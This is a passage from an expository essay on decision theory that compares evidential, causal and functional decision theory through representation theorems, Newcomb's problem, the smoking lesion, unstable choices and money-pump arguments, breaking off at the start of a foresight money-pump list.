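The averaging axiom concerns two propositions that can't both be true. If the agent prefers one to the other, the proposition that one or the other is true must rank strictly between them. If she is indifferent, it must rank level with both. For example, news that she has won either a car or a bicycle is better than news of the bicycle and worse than news of the car. This axiom takes the place of the sure-thing principle, but it doesn't require acts and states to be independent.

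The impartiality axiom makes it possible to find probabilities. Suppose our traveller will get exactly one of several holidays, is indifferent between Bangkok and Lisbon, and prefers Cardiff to both. If she is also indifferent between the news "Bangkok or Cardiff" and the news "Lisbon or Cardiff", she must think Bangkok and Lisbon equally likely. If she thought Bangkok more likely, "Bangkok or Cardiff" would give her a smaller chance of Cardiff than "Lisbon or Cardiff" and so be worse news. Impartiality requires her to remain indifferent if we replace Cardiff with any other destination she likes more or less than Bangkok.

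This axiom is less obvious than averaging. Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it", and that our prior belief in the result justifies it. A derivation can't add much support for its conclusion if one of its premises is justified by belief in that conclusion. The Stanford entry, by contrast, suggests that any reasonable person would satisfy the axiom, for the reason the traveller's case illustrates.

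If the agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, some probabilities P and desirabilities V fit them according to Jeffrey's formula:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A & S)

This is the evidential formula, and it gives the same answer for any set of states. We can check this with the beliefs of the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
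| She takes both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

To evaluate one-boxing, we rescale the first row to sum to 1, which gives 0.99 and 0.01. The value is $990,000 whether we split the row into "full or empty" or "right or wrong", because a one-boxer finds the box full exactly when the prediction was right. A two-boxer finds it full exactly when the prediction was wrong, so both splits again give the same cells, and the value is $11,000.

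Evidential decision theory can therefore be derived without first choosing a set of states. But the theorem only derives a ranking of news. Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness for getting what the agent wants, and calculated both for the same agent. A two-boxer can accept all of Bolker's axioms as conditions on how she ranks news, agree that "I take one box" would be very good news, and still take both boxes. To recommend one-boxing, an evidentialist needs the further premise that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news.

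### Two sets of beliefs behind one ranking

Savage's theorem yields exactly one set of probabilities, but Bolker's generally doesn't. The same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. For example, suppose that tomorrow will bring either sun or rain, and that we measure desirability from a zero point where the agent learns nothing new. Both of these descriptions could fit her:

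| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Description A | probability 1/3, desirability 2 | probability 2/3, desirability −1 |
| Description B | probability 2/3, desirability 1 | probability 1/3, desirability −2 |

To get from A to B, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + V/2, where V is its desirability in A, and divide V by the same amount. The product of probability and desirability stays the same, so the new numbers still satisfy Jeffrey's formula. If every desirability in A is safely above −2, the new probabilities are positive and a proposition with a higher desirability in A also has a higher one in B. A and B therefore rank all propositions the same way, including the finer ones about what she does in the sun or the rain. Yet she expects rain in A, while in B she expects sun and dreads rain more.

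This is a serious problem for economists who think that preferences are our only evidence about what someone believes. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, and that Savage got a single set of probabilities only by demanding too much of preferences. Joyce's remedy is to treat the agent's judgements about which events are more likely than others as a second starting point, with their own axioms. If she considers rain more likely than sun, description B is wrong. With enough such judgements, only one set of probabilities remains, and the desirabilities are then unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

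### Armendt's conditional preferences

CDT had no theorem of this kind when Gibbard and Harper published it, and Ellery Eells objected that without one, nothing guaranteed that CDT applied widely. Armendt's *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986) supplied such a theorem for Skyrms's version, using axioms that the economist Peter Fishburn had published in 1973.

The new concept is conditional preference, which is how much the agent wants one thing under the hypothesis that another is true. For example, she wants to go swimming less under the hypothesis that it rains here this afternoon, but just as much under the hypothesis that it snows in Tibet. Wanting one thing under the hypothesis of another isn't the same as wanting both. She very much wants medical insurance under the hypothesis that she is seriously ill in hospital, but she doesn't want to be in hospital under the hypothesis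 that she has insurance.

Fishburn's axioms include an averaging principle for hypotheses. If she would like swimming on a sunny holiday at least as much as on a cloudy one, then swimming on a holiday that could be either must fall between the two (or level with them). Her probabilities show in how far along the interval it falls. The theorem gives her a single set of probabilities, with utilities that obey

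U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A given S)

The weights here are unconditional, as in CDT. This formula averages over the hypotheses under which the agent assesses an act, whereas Jeffrey's averages over the ways the act could come about.

The framework also includes an act's evidential value, which is its utility under the hypothesis that the agent performs it. For the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has a utility of $501,000. Under the hypothesis that she takes both, the opaque box is probably empty, and the utility of taking both is $11,000. Under the hypothesis that she takes only one, the utility of taking both is $991,000. Armendt thinks EDT fails in exactly those problems where supposing that an agent performs an act changes how much she wants to perform it.

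He uses such changes to find suitable states without asking the agent what causes what. Once she supposes that a suitable state holds, also supposing that she performs an act must not change her preference for that act. "Full or empty" passes this test. If she supposes that the box is full, taking both is worth $1,001,000, whether or not she also supposes that she takes both. "Right or wrong" fails because if she supposes only that the prediction is right, she doesn't know what is in the box, and taking both is worth $501,000. If she also supposes that she takes both, the box must be empty, and taking both is worth $1,000.

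Joyce finds the test suggestive but can't see where causation enters it. He also objects to one of Fishburn's axioms, which requires that, for any two events, the agent would prefer some act given the first event to the same act given the second. If the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness, it is hard to think of an act that would be preferable given the asteroid.

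The axioms also don't seem to force an evidentialist to take both boxes. Armendt shows that, when outcomes are fully described, his theory agrees with EDT if the agent is indifferent between an act and the same act under the hypothesis that she performs it. He considers it highly plausible that the agent in Newcomb's problem is not indifferent in this way, but this is a judgement about the problem that a committed one-boxer might not share.

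### Joyce's theorem

Joyce went back to Bolker's theorem and generalised it. His agent has preferences and judgements of likelihood under various suppositions, including the supposition that she performs each act. Write P(X ‖ A) for the probability of X on the supposition that A. Joyce requires three things of it:

- for each A, the numbers P(X ‖ A) obey the laws of probability;
- A itself has probability 1 on the supposition that A;
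- P(X ‖ A) is at least as high as the ordinary probability that X and A are both true.

The value of an act is the average utility of the possible worlds W, which are complete descriptions of everything relevant, on the supposition that she performs it:

V(A) = Σ P(W ‖ A) × u(W)

The first step of the proof treats each supposition separately. Under each one, the agent's preferences must satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, and her comparisons of likelihood must satisfy a separate set of axioms. Together, these axioms determine a unique set of probabilities for that supposition and a utility scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. The probabilities are comparable across suppositions because Joyce also has axioms for judgements such as "X is more likely if I take one box than Y is if I take both".

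We still have to join the utility scales. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a prospect worth 10 on the two-boxing scale and one worth 0 on the one-boxing scale, and also between prospects worth 14 and 1 on those respective scales. Four units on the two-boxing scale then equal one unit on the one-boxing scale, and we convert a two-boxing value v to the one-boxing scale with the formula v/4 − 2.5. Two such matches fix the conversion between any two scales that overlap. Scales that don't overlap must be linked by a chain of intermediate ones, and Joyce admits that he assumes "by fiat" that such a chain always exists. Two more axioms complete the proof. The first requires that supposing something doesn't change how much the agent values a complete world, and the second that her preferences don't contradict her judgements of likelihood. The probabilities are then unique, and so are the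 utilities once we choose a zero and a unit.

Whether the theorem yields evidential or causal expected utility depends on an additional condition about how supposing an act changes the agent's beliefs. An evidentialist requires her to use conditional probability, which means discarding the worlds where she doesn't perform the act and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A causal decision theorist requires her supposition to follow her beliefs about what would happen if she performed the act. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains imaging, the method Joyce uses. The agent moves all of each world's probability to the world or worlds that would have been actual if she had performed the act.

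For the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem, imaging on one-boxing moves the 0.005 from "takes both, full" to "takes one, full", and the 0.495 from "takes both, empty" to "takes one, empty", because her act wouldn't have changed the contents. The box is then full with probability 0.5. The same axioms give both theories' answers:

| Method of supposing | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both | Value of taking one | Value of taking both |
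|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Imaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Imaging can also spread one world's probability over several others, which is useful when there is no fact about what would have happened. Gallow's example is a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Stalnaker's original formula, which uses the probabilities of such conditionals, gives the bet a value of zero, so the agent may take it. Imaging assigns half the probability to each loss, so the bet has a value of −$99.50.

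Joyce's version of CDT no longer needs special states. If we divide Newcomb's problem by whether the prediction is right or wrong, imaging on one-boxing makes the prediction right with probability 0.5, the chance that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The values are again $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. The dispute over which kind of independence counts has become a dispute over which kind of supposition to use.

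Joyce's theorem also helps evidentialists, because it allows a generalised conditional probability that is defined for acts an agent is sure she won't perform. Jeffrey's formula is undefined for acts with a probability of zero, so an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can't use it to say that one-boxing would have been better news.

### Which supposition to use

Before these theorems, an evidentialist could say that EDT had a foundation and CDT did not. Joyce set out to remove that advantage and succeeded. On his account, both theories measure an act's value by the expected value of the worlds it might belong to, but they differ on the standpoint from which the agent should estimate how likely those worlds are.

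Joyce's axioms don't select that standpoint, so he needs a separate argument for the causal one. In a passage Gallow quotes, Joyce says that making a decision is essentially subjunctive, meaning that to evaluate an act is to ask what would happen if one performed it. If the undecided agent took both boxes, she would leave with $1,000 more than if she took one, whatever the predictor did. The 0.99 that EDT uses describes what she would believe after learning that she had taken one box, which isn't what she is trying to find out when she deliberates.

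This is a plausible description of how people usually deliberate. But an evidentialist can reply that ordinary deliberation doesn't distinguish the two standpoints, because what an act would bring about is usually also what it is evidence for. Jeffrey preferred principles without causal relations because they assume less. Eells argued that EDT gives the same recommendations as causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. If she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever option she takes. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes.

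Eells's argument assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires and how they produce her choice. Paul Horwich points out that she may not know how they produce it, in which case her choice is still evidence. Jordan Howard Sobel adds that even when EDT recommends the right act in this way, it does so for the wrong reason. The argument also doesn't help an evidentialist who wants to defend one-boxing.

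Other theorists have looked for a property that only one of the theories has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bacon (2022) shows that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, and Nielsen (2024) shows that only CDT respects the value of information. Such results can give people who already accept Joyce's axioms a reason to favour CDT, but they add a premise that an evidentialist who finds one-boxing obviously right has reason to doubt.

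### The position of functional decision theory

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a theorem that derives FDT in particular from axioms about preference. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's theorem instead. This is reasonable up to a point, because FDT's way of supposing can satisfy Joyce's three requirements, at least in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the undecided agent imagines that her decision function returns "one box". She moves the 0.495 probability from "takes both, empty" to "takes one, full", because a predictor that had modelled her correctly would have foreseen the different output. She moves the 0.005 from "takes both, full" to "takes one, empty", on the assumption that a predictor that had modelled her wrongly would still have been wrong. The box is then full with probability 0.99, and one-boxing is worth $990,000.

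However, Joyce's theorem provides a foundation for a particular theory only when combined with a rule for supposing. For EDT, the rule is arithmetic. For CDT, it depends on the agent's beliefs about what her acts would cause. Philosophers analyse these beliefs in different ways, but people form and test them all the time. FDT needs a rule for what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

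Suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337 instead of 7,336. Both calculators described earlier would presumably display 7,337. But it is unclear whether 6,289 + 1,048 would then be 7,338 or stay at 7,337, and whether subtraction would still undo addition. For given inputs, the output of the agent's decision function is as fixed as a sum, although she doesn't know it until she finishes deliberating. One of the two outputs she is comparing is therefore mathematically impossible.

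The usual accounts of supposition fail here because the agent has to suppose something impossible. On Stalnaker's analysis, a conditional whose "if" clause is true in no possible world is automatically true. So if the function in fact returns "two boxes", then "if it returned 'one box', the opaque box would be full" and "if it returned 'one box', the opaque box would be empty" are both true. Joyce's requirements can't be met either, because what the agent supposes must have probability 1 on that supposition, while the laws of probability give an impossible proposition probability 0.

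A defender of FDT could let the agent treat both outputs as possible until she works out which is correct. Her suppositions would then meet Joyce's requirements again, as in the calculation above. But she would still need to know which other facts to change along with the output, and she can't work that out from the mathematics, which rules out one of the outputs. In Newcomb's problem the answer seems obvious because we are told that the predictor modelled her. It is much less obvious when another person merely reasons somewhat as she does.

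Recent work on CDT by Halpern and Piermont suggests what a better foundation might look like. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* uses Pearl's causal models, in which equations connect a set of variables. It shows that if someone's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can infer from them what she thinks causes what. A similar theorem for FDT would start from preferences between different settings of a function's output and recover the agent's view of what depends on what. It isn't clear that anyone has such preferences. A person can say whether she would rather have a doctor lower her blood pressure or her weight, because she has some idea of what each would change. To say whether she would rather have a function return one value or another, she would already need the view of what depends on what that the theorem is supposed to provide.

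## Dominance and judgements about particular cases

The representation theorems leave open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. Philosophers who try to settle this usually argue from a simpler principle, such as dominance, or from judgements about what someone should do in a particular case.

### The dominance argument

The best-known argument for taking both boxes needs no probabilities. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version that we can set out in four premises:

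1. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. The agent's choice makes no difference to which it contains.
3. Whichever it contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If one option is better than another in every state, and the agent's choice has no influence on the state, she should prefer the better option.

She should therefore take both boxes. The first three premises only describe the problem, so an evidentialist has to reject the dominance principle in the fourth.

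Without the condition about influence, the principle would imply that the student with an exam shouldn't study, since not studying is more fun whether she passes or fails. Causal decision theorists avoid this conclusion by applying dominance only to states that the acts can't influence. Evidentialists apply it only to states that are equally probable whichever act the agent performs. Studying influences whether the student passes and makes passing more probable, so both restrictions avoid the conclusion, and the example doesn't show which is right. The agent's choice can't influence what is in the opaque box but is evidence about it, so an evidentialist can accept a dominance principle and still take one box.

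### The friend behind the boxes

Suppose a friend of the agent stands behind the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one. Neal (2026) traces this example to Nozick in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes, since this yields an extra $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the agent can follow this advice without hearing it, even if the friend doesn't exist.

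It isn't always possible to do what a better-informed friend would advise. Suppose some miners are in one of two shafts, a flood is coming, and a rescuer can block only one shaft. He doesn't know where the miners are, and blocking the wrong shaft would be a disaster, so it may be best to block neither. An informed friend would tell him to block a particular shaft, but he doesn't know which. The agent in Newcomb's problem does know which act her friend would recommend, so doing something else is harder for her to justify.

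The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, replies in a passage Neal quotes that the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the box before she learns what is in it, but not afterwards. Ahmed thinks these are different problems that may have different rational answers. The friend's advice is right for someone who has looked, but the agent hasn't. Anyone who insists that the difference can't matter, because looking doesn't change what the agent can cause, is assuming that EDT is wrong.

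This position is consistent, but it requires the evidentialist to take one box even though she is certain that anyone who knew the boxes' contents and wished her well would want her to take both.

### A bet on one's own act

Ahmed has also described cases in which he thinks dominance fails even with the causal restriction. In one that Kment discusses, the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act counts as a bet on P, the claim that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws, guarantees that she keeps her arm down.

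| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She cannot influence what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, and raising her arm is $9 better whether P is true or false. But P is false if she raises it, so she loses $1, and true if she keeps it down, so she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down.

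The table is misleading because two of its cells are impossible. She can't raise her arm if the past and the laws guarantee that she doesn't, so she can't win the $10. A causal decision theorist could reply that if she had raised her arm, yesterday would have been slightly different. This reply gives the right answer in this case, but Kment describes a similar bet in which it gives the wrong one.

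Kment therefore rejects the dominance principle behind orthodox CDT and proposes a restricted version. On his account, the agent holds fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws, and evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. It follows that she should use EDT on the assumption that those facts determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. If she isn't sure, she takes a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is.

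This gives the intuitive answer about the arm, but it makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem depend on the agent's metaphysical beliefs. Someone certain that facts outside her influence determine her choice should use EDT and take one box, while someone certain that they don't should take both. A causal decision theorist may find it hard to believe that a view about determinism should matter so much when the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

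### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which the textbook chapter presents with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. She thinks her chance of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't, but only because the gene causes both smoking and cancer. Under EDT, the expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke. Yet smoking can't harm her, so she would be giving up a pleasure only to avoid bad news. Almost everyone who discusses the case thinks she should smoke.

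Evidentialists usually reply with the "tickle defence", which resembles Eells's argument about Newcomb's problem. If the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, the agent can notice how much she wants to smoke. Suppose she has a strong craving and concludes that her chance of cancer is 0.7. Smoking would give her no further evidence, so the chance is 0.7 whether or not she smokes. EDT then values smoking at −6 and not smoking at −7, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

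Neal suspects that this defence is an attempt to remove causation from a judgement that people make on causal grounds. He also describes a version of the case in which the defence fails. Everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. The lesion affects only which decision rule people use, and those who have it tend to use one that recommends smoking. The agent has no special craving to notice, so her decision to smoke is itself evidence that she has the lesion.

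Ahmed calls this kind of influence absurd, since a realistic lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. Eells objected that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion couldn't affect which rule they used. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. He replies to Eells that intelligent people have disagreed about the correct rule for decades, so they can't all be right.

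Neal thinks that the agent should still smoke, and he uses the case against Ahmed's reply about the informed friend. If she could pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, EDT would apparently recommend paying, and then smoking whatever the result. This looks like a waste of money. But the judgement is less secure here than in the original case, because few people have firm intuitions about a lesion that changes someone's decision theory. In the original case, where the judgement is secure, the tickle defence lets EDT agree with it.

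Neal gives a more ordinary example, in which a voter is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal candidate, as she does, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks that whether she votes is evidence of whether other conscientious people will, but not of what anyone else will do. Under EDT, she therefore has a reason not to vote, because voting would be evidence of a high turnout for the other side. She may also have reason to stay at home under CDT, but only because voting takes time and one vote is very unlikely to matter. The EDT reason is a strange one for not voting.

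### Choices that undermine themselves

The cases against CDT are mostly ones in which the agent's leaning towards an act gives her a reason to do something else. The textbook chapter has an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. A demon has predicted her choice and filled the boxes accordingly:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
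| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she considers the three predictions equally likely, red's expected value under CDT is about £103, and the others' is £100 each. But once she is inclined to choose red, she should expect that the demon predicted red, which makes green better. If she is then inclined to choose green, the transparent box looks best.

One response is that she should keep deliberating until her beliefs and inclinations stop changing each other. Suppose the demon never errs, so that her confidence in each prediction matches her confidence that she will choose that way. If she considers red twice as likely as green and rules out the transparent box, red and green are each worth £110. She then has no reason to lean further towards either. EDT recommends red without this repeated deliberation, because someone who takes red can expect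 £120.

In Death in Damascus, a case Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, a man in Damascus meets Death and learns that Death has already predicted where he will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Whichever city he leans towards, he should expect Death to be there, so the other looks safer. Once he has chosen, CDT therefore implies that he should have chosen the other.

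If he deliberates until his beliefs settle, he will think Death equally likely to be in either city, and CDT will permit both choices. That seems reasonable when the cities are equally attractive. But suppose he values survival at 100 and the ride at −1, and Death's predictions are right 90% of the time. Under EDT, staying is worth 10 and riding is worth 9. Under CDT, his beliefs settle when he gives Death a 50.5% chance of being in Damascus, which makes both options worth 49.5. He may therefore ride, at a loss of 1, even though he knows that riders survive no more often than people who stay.

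Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, from 2007, is harder for CDT because one choice seems clearly wrong. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. We can give the case some numbers:

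- Not pressing is worth 0. Pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is.
- Before he deliberates, he thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath.
- If he learned that he was going to press, he would raise this to 90%. If he learned that he wasn't, he would lower it to 2%.

Pressing the button can't make Paul a psychopath, so CDT uses the 5% and values pressing at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. CDT therefore recommends pressing, which most people judge a terrible idea. EDT uses the 90% and values pressing at −80.

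A causal decision theorist can reply that the 5% is out of date as soon as Paul is about to press. As he leans towards pressing, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath, and above 10%, according to CDT, he should not press. If he then becomes confident that he won't press, the probability that he is a psychopath falls towards 2% and pressing looks good again. The probability settles at 10%, when he thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that he will press. This reply improves CDT's advice, but at 10% pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, so CDT still permits him to press, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks that pressing would be a mistake.

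A stricter rule would allow only an act that still looks best assuming the agent has chosen it. Neither of Paul's options meets this condition, since choosing either makes the other look better. Neal mentions that Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace recommend randomising with the probabilities at which the agent's beliefs settle. He also describes how someone might do this unintentionally. An agent in another unstable problem has a button that switches her provisional choice, and a clock will make it final at a moment she can't foresee. She keeps switching back and forth, so the outcome is effectively random. This explains how she could reach a decision, but it doesn't show that the decision is good.

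### Newcomb's problem with an ordinary predictor

One reason to distrust judgements about Newcomb's problem is that nobody has ever faced a nearly infallible predictor. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because philosophers haven't considered concrete versions of the problem. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

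Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by ordinary facts such as education, height and birthplace, and finds out how often each group takes one box. Asking people what they would do wouldn't be reliable, so the predictor puts a sample of them in what they believe is a real Newcomb problem and watches what they do. It has to deceive them about its record, because it doesn't have one yet. It may have to repeat the trial until it claims an accuracy it can achieve.

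In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each group, it is right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger group. It is then right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

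For the theories to disagree, the agent must also think that this accuracy applies to her, given everything she knows about herself. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her degree, and has heard her classmates scoff at one-boxers, can work out that the box is empty, so she learns nothing new about it from her own choice. But if she doesn't know which group she is in, and has no other relevant information, she should think that the probability that the prediction matches her choice equals the predictor's overall accuracy.

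Neal also considers the case where she knows her group and the sizes of the groups, but not how their members choose. If the predictor is 70% accurate, the groups are split 80/20 and she has an open mind about how each group chooses, she should be about 72% confident that the prediction matches her choice if she is in the larger group, and 63% if she is in the smaller. Both figures are high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Her private knowledge could lower her confidence further. Neal admits that this is the main threat to a real version of the case, but thinks his argument only needs a version we can easily imagine.

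Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal doubts this. Some evidence comes from 1992, when Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They also told the subjects that 92% of people who chose one box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the 40, 65% chose one box. However, the program didn't exist, and the prize was worth only about a dollar, so the subjects had little reason to think hard.

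### One prediction for everybody

Neal thinks that people should take both boxes when the predictor uses groups, and he supports this with a simpler, impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. It fills everyone's opaque box if most Torontonians would take one box, and otherwise leaves every opaque box empty. The agent knows that 80% of Torontonians would choose the same way, but not which way, and she considers herself typical.

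If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that most people would do the same and that the box is full. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But everyone in Toronto faces boxes with the same contents, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. This means the argument from average winnings, examined in a later section, fails within this population.

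Neal sees a similar structure in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. In his version, cooperating costs a player $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000. EDT recommends cooperating if doing so makes a player even slightly more confident that the other will cooperate. It does so for a player whose knowledge of how such people behave is equivalent to having seen fewer than 1,000 of them, half of whom cooperated. Neal thinks that a purely selfish player should not cooperate, and that people who disagree are letting a moral judgement affect their answer.

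To explain why the Torontonian should take both boxes, Neal asks what could connect her choice with everyone else's. Perhaps the climate affects how Torontonians think, or many of them share genes or have read the same books. If she knew exactly what the connection was, he argues, she would see that taking both boxes was right, just as smoking is right in the lesion case. Because this is true of every possible connection, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know which connection is real. He thinks one-boxers go wrong because the real causes are too numerous and obscure to picture.

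This is the weakest point in the argument. An agent who knew every detail of the connection might well gain no further evidence from her choice, and EDT would then also recommend taking both boxes. But inferring that she should take both boxes before she knows the details requires a form of dominance reasoning. Ahmed rejects this inference in the case of the informed friend, and he could reject it here for the same reason. The concrete description is a reply to people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction. It may also persuade someone who hadn't noticed how ordinary the correlation could be, but it can't persuade a committed evidentialist, who will agree with all the details and still take one box.

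### Prediction by simulation

Neal gives a different answer for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that only a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts could achieve, say, 99.99% accuracy, because a choice can depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. He also assumes that a simulation this detailed would be conscious. The agent then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and should give each possibility a probability of 1/2.

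If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. As long as she cares about the real person's winnings in either case, CDT recommends taking one box, because its expected value is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 higher than that of taking both. Neal concludes that the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor is correct but doesn't support EDT.

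The calculation is sound, but its assumptions are open to question. If a simulation cared only about itself, it would gain nothing from either choice. The agent would then decide as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about the real person when their thoughts are nearly identical. He also accepts that someone could say the case is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent isn't sure the predictor has already filled the boxes.

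A nearly perfect predictor might not need a simulation. We can predict that a competent accountant will add two numbers correctly without imagining her thoughts, and a predictor might foresee where someone's reasoning will lead in the same way. If that is possible for at least some agents who don't know what the predictor foresaw, CDT still tells them to take both boxes, and the intuition that they should take only one still counts against CDT.

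### When a principle and a judgement conflict

Someone who accepts the causal dominance principle but thinks the agent in Ahmed's bet should keep her arm down must reject that judgement, restrict the principle, or argue that the case isn't what it seems. The tickle defence is an argument of the third kind about the smoking lesion, and Neal's simulated-agent argument is one about the nearly perfect predictor.

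Sometimes a judgement about a case shows that a principle is badly worded without favouring either side. Causal decision theorists often say that an agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. In one of Kment's examples, the world will improve tomorrow if either the agent or Mary presses a button today, and the agent is certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If the agent presses first, her act will cause the improvement, but she has no reason to press, because the improvement will happen whatever she does. A causal decision theorist can accept this and ask instead how things would differ if the agent acted differently.

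Restricting a principle is more convincing when the restriction explains why the principle failed. Dominance fails in the student's case because studying changes her chance of passing, and this explanation covers many other cases. Kment's restriction also has a rationale, since it is hard to see why an agent should care about the payoff in an impossible cell. But he doesn't claim that his theory can yet handle cases such as Egan's, so it's too early to say that it fits all the judgements it should.

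Some judgements are also better evidence than others. The judgement that one should smoke is useful because people on both sides share it. Judgements about Newcomb's problem are less useful because people divide over the case much as they divide over the theories. We can reasonably trust a judgement less if it changes when someone fills in the details, or if only supporters of one theory make it.

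None of this settles how many awkward verdicts someone should accept before giving up a principle. A causal decision theorist may be so sure of dominance that she approves of Paul pressing the button, and an evidentialist may be so sure that one-boxing is right that she gives up smoking even in the version where the lesion affects her decision rule. Defenders of FDT likewise trust the reasoning behind their theory more than most people's reaction to its advice in the Bomb case, discussed later.

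## Justifying expected utility by its results: sure losses and the long run

An axiom that seems obvious to one philosopher can seem too strong to another. Its defenders usually reply that people who violate it will accept trades or bets that are certain to leave them worse off. Others defend expected utility without the axioms, by claiming that people who maximise it do best over a long series of choices.

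### Paying to end up where one started

The car buyer in the discussion of transitivity judged each pair of cars on a different quality, and she prefers car A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she owns A, and a dealer offers her three swaps at $1 each. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the car she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the swaps.

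Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces it to a 1955 paper in which a dean takes $60 in bribes from a new professor by exchanging three job contracts in a circle. The argument assumes that someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get the thing she prefers. What she gives up doesn't have to be money, as long as she ends up with something worse in a respect she cares about and no better in any other. Decision theorists say she has followed a dominated strategy.

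The argument can't rely on the buyer's ignorance, because anyone can lose to a better-informed dealer. But if she knows about all three offers, she can see where the trades lead and may simply refuse the first one, as Frederic Schick objected in 1986.

We can check this by backward induction, which means working out her last choice first. If she reaches the last offer with B, she will swap it for A. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with A and be $3 poorer, whereas if she refuses it, she will keep C and be only $1 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and paying $1 for C, so she accepts it, and the dealer gets only $1 from her in total.

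### A pump that works on people who look ahead

Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) with a dealer who repeats offers that the buyer has refused. But his pump assumes that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, and it's not clear why she should. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this assumption. In their version, the buyer owns A and knows that the dealer will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

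1. Pay $1 to keep A.
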